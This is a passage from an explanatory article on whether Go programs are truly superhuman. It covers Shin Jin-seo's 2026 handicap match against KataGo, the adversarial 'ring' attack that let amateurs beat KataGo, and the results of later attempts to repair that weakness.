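Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect the 18 points. KataGo upset this plan in the first game with an unusual second move that, he said, made a month of preparation useless. He lost that game and won the other two.

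The terms favoured Shin in other ways. He had five hours a game and KataGo had 20 seconds a move, on a computer with four graphics cards of a type first sold in 2020, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *인간 승리···신진서, AI 카타고에 두 점 접바둑 1패 후 2승 ‘역전 우승’*. The newspaper also reports that he let his chance of winning fall from 99 per cent midway through each of the first two games.

Many Go experts had thought one win would be a success for Shin, and some analysts had suggested a human might need a six-stone handicap. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes Shin as saying he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. He was right to be careful, since a player with only a 30 per cent chance in each game would win such a series about one time in five. The result suggests the gap is nearer two stones than six, at least when the machine has to move quickly.

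#### The encircled group

By then, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, had beaten a version of KataGo while giving it a nine-stone head start. He used a method that he and his colleagues, including Wang and Gleave, had discovered by training a second program to find KataGo's weaknesses.

KataGo had learned by playing itself, but Wang and colleagues trained their attacking program against fixed copies of KataGo, using only the attacker's side of each game. During its search, the attacker could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. It started with random play and played stronger versions of KataGo as it improved.

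The first attacker used a technicality in the scoring rules to trick KataGo into ending the game too early. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a new attacker, which found a real weakness in how KataGo plays Go.

A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is alive, meaning safe from capture, if it encloses two separate spaces that the opponent cannot fill. Strong players constantly judge which groups are alive, and KataGo misjudges one unusual shape. The attack has three stages:

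1. The attacker places a small group of stones and induces KataGo to surround it, so that KataGo's own stones form a large closed ring.
2. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could still save it, but it plays elsewhere because its network treats the ring as safe.
3. The attacker fills the last empty points and captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent. It often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when the ring of stones can no longer be saved.

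The attacker won 97 per cent of its games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search a move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it used ten million steps a move, which takes more than an hour per move on good home equipment.

The attacker otherwise plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily. Yet by the Elo formula, its 97 per cent score against KataGo would place it 600 points above KataGo and therefore far above every professional. A single rating cannot capture the fact that the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker.

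Pelrine learned the method from the attacker's games and needed no computer while playing. On an online Go server, he beat the strongest program available there, a customised KataGo, in 14 games out of 15. According to *Human games*, he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Other people have used the method against several more programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt, which is from the Chinese company Tencent.

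### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, Wu began to repair KataGo by starting about one in 1,250 of its training games from a position in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 steps a move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker against the repaired program, the attacker began to win again with a slightly different ring.

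Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was more of Wu's training, which they tested by attacking later versions of KataGo. For the second, they put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the program then trained against it. The third was a new program built on a transformer, a different kind of neural network. They tried this because Wu had suggested that KataGo's kind of network judges groups by a local rule that fails on large ones.

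| Program | Steps of search a move | Wins for the newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program built on a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

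The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' shorter account. The rows do not form a trend, because the attackers had different amounts of training.

The transformer's failure makes Wu's explanation less likely. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself will seldom encounter an attack on a large ring, since neither side has learned how to exploit one.

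Some of their results favour the defence. One attacker trained against the nine-round program won 81 per cent of its games at 512 steps of search but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Defending against a known attack also takes little computing. But a new attack takes less computing than a new program. The attacker that still won 42 per cent after nine rounds had used about a quarter of the computing that went into the program it beat.

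Nearly all the reliable attacks were variations on the ring, and a human can deal with one variation about as easily as another. But one attacker exploited a rule against repeating positions to get KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, and it won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 steps. Human experts could also carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

The newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024. Wu has continued to train KataGo since, so the present version may be safer. But the earlier repairs also seemed to work until somebody trained a new attacker against them, so a long period without a successful attack would not show that the weakness has gone. Shin's games in 2026 are little evidence either way, because he was trying to avoid fights.

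### Two meanings of winning completely

If victory means beating the best humans at normal play, the question is settled in both chess and Go. No grandmaster is known to have beaten a leading chess program under tournament conditions since 2005. In Go, Shin still asked for a two-stone handicap against KataGo, even though he had months to prepare and the ring attack had been public for more than three years.

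People who hold this view can also point out that professionals used KataGo for about three years without finding the weakness. Finding it took a second program and the equivalent of more than 2,200 days of work by a single graphics processor. That program attacked a copy of KataGo that could not change in response, whereas a human who lost a large ring of stones once would watch for the danger in the next game.

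Others think that a program has not won completely if an amateur can learn to beat it. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion that took place after strong human players had used the attack, states this view in its title. The attacker has no special powers during a game and wins under the ordinary rules. Kasparov chose moves to exploit Deep Blue's weaknesses, and nobody suggested that his wins should not count. Excluding a method because a computer discovered it also seems arbitrary, since every professional now studies with computers. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on Shin's match, thought that even three stones would have been difficult without ten years of such study.

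The second view is right about the 2022 version of KataGo, which was not dominant, since Pelrine beat it in 14 games out of 15. But the weakness is specific to particular programs and does not show that humans can still compete with machines at Go in general. Pelrine would have lost to the same program if he had played normally.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a win. Someone who refuses to count any win gained through a blind spot will not be persuaded by more of them. For everyone else, the question is how many weaknesses remain. One participant in the online discussion said that KataGo might have one or two faults that more training would remove, or so many that a new attacker would always find another. On balance, the experiments up to 2024 support the second possibility, although most of the faults they found were closely related.

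A public match could test this. Organisers would give strong players a copy of the current KataGo several months in advance so that they could train attackers against it. The players would then face KataGo without computer help, on even terms and for a large prize. If they lost all of 100 games, their chance of winning a game would be at most about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If they won regularly, Wu could repair the program and the organisers could repeat the match with new attackers.

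A stricter test, without human players, could pit KataGo at normal search depths against attacking programs with as much training as KataGo itself. If they repeatedly failed to beat it, the second view would lose most of its support, though Go would still not be solved.
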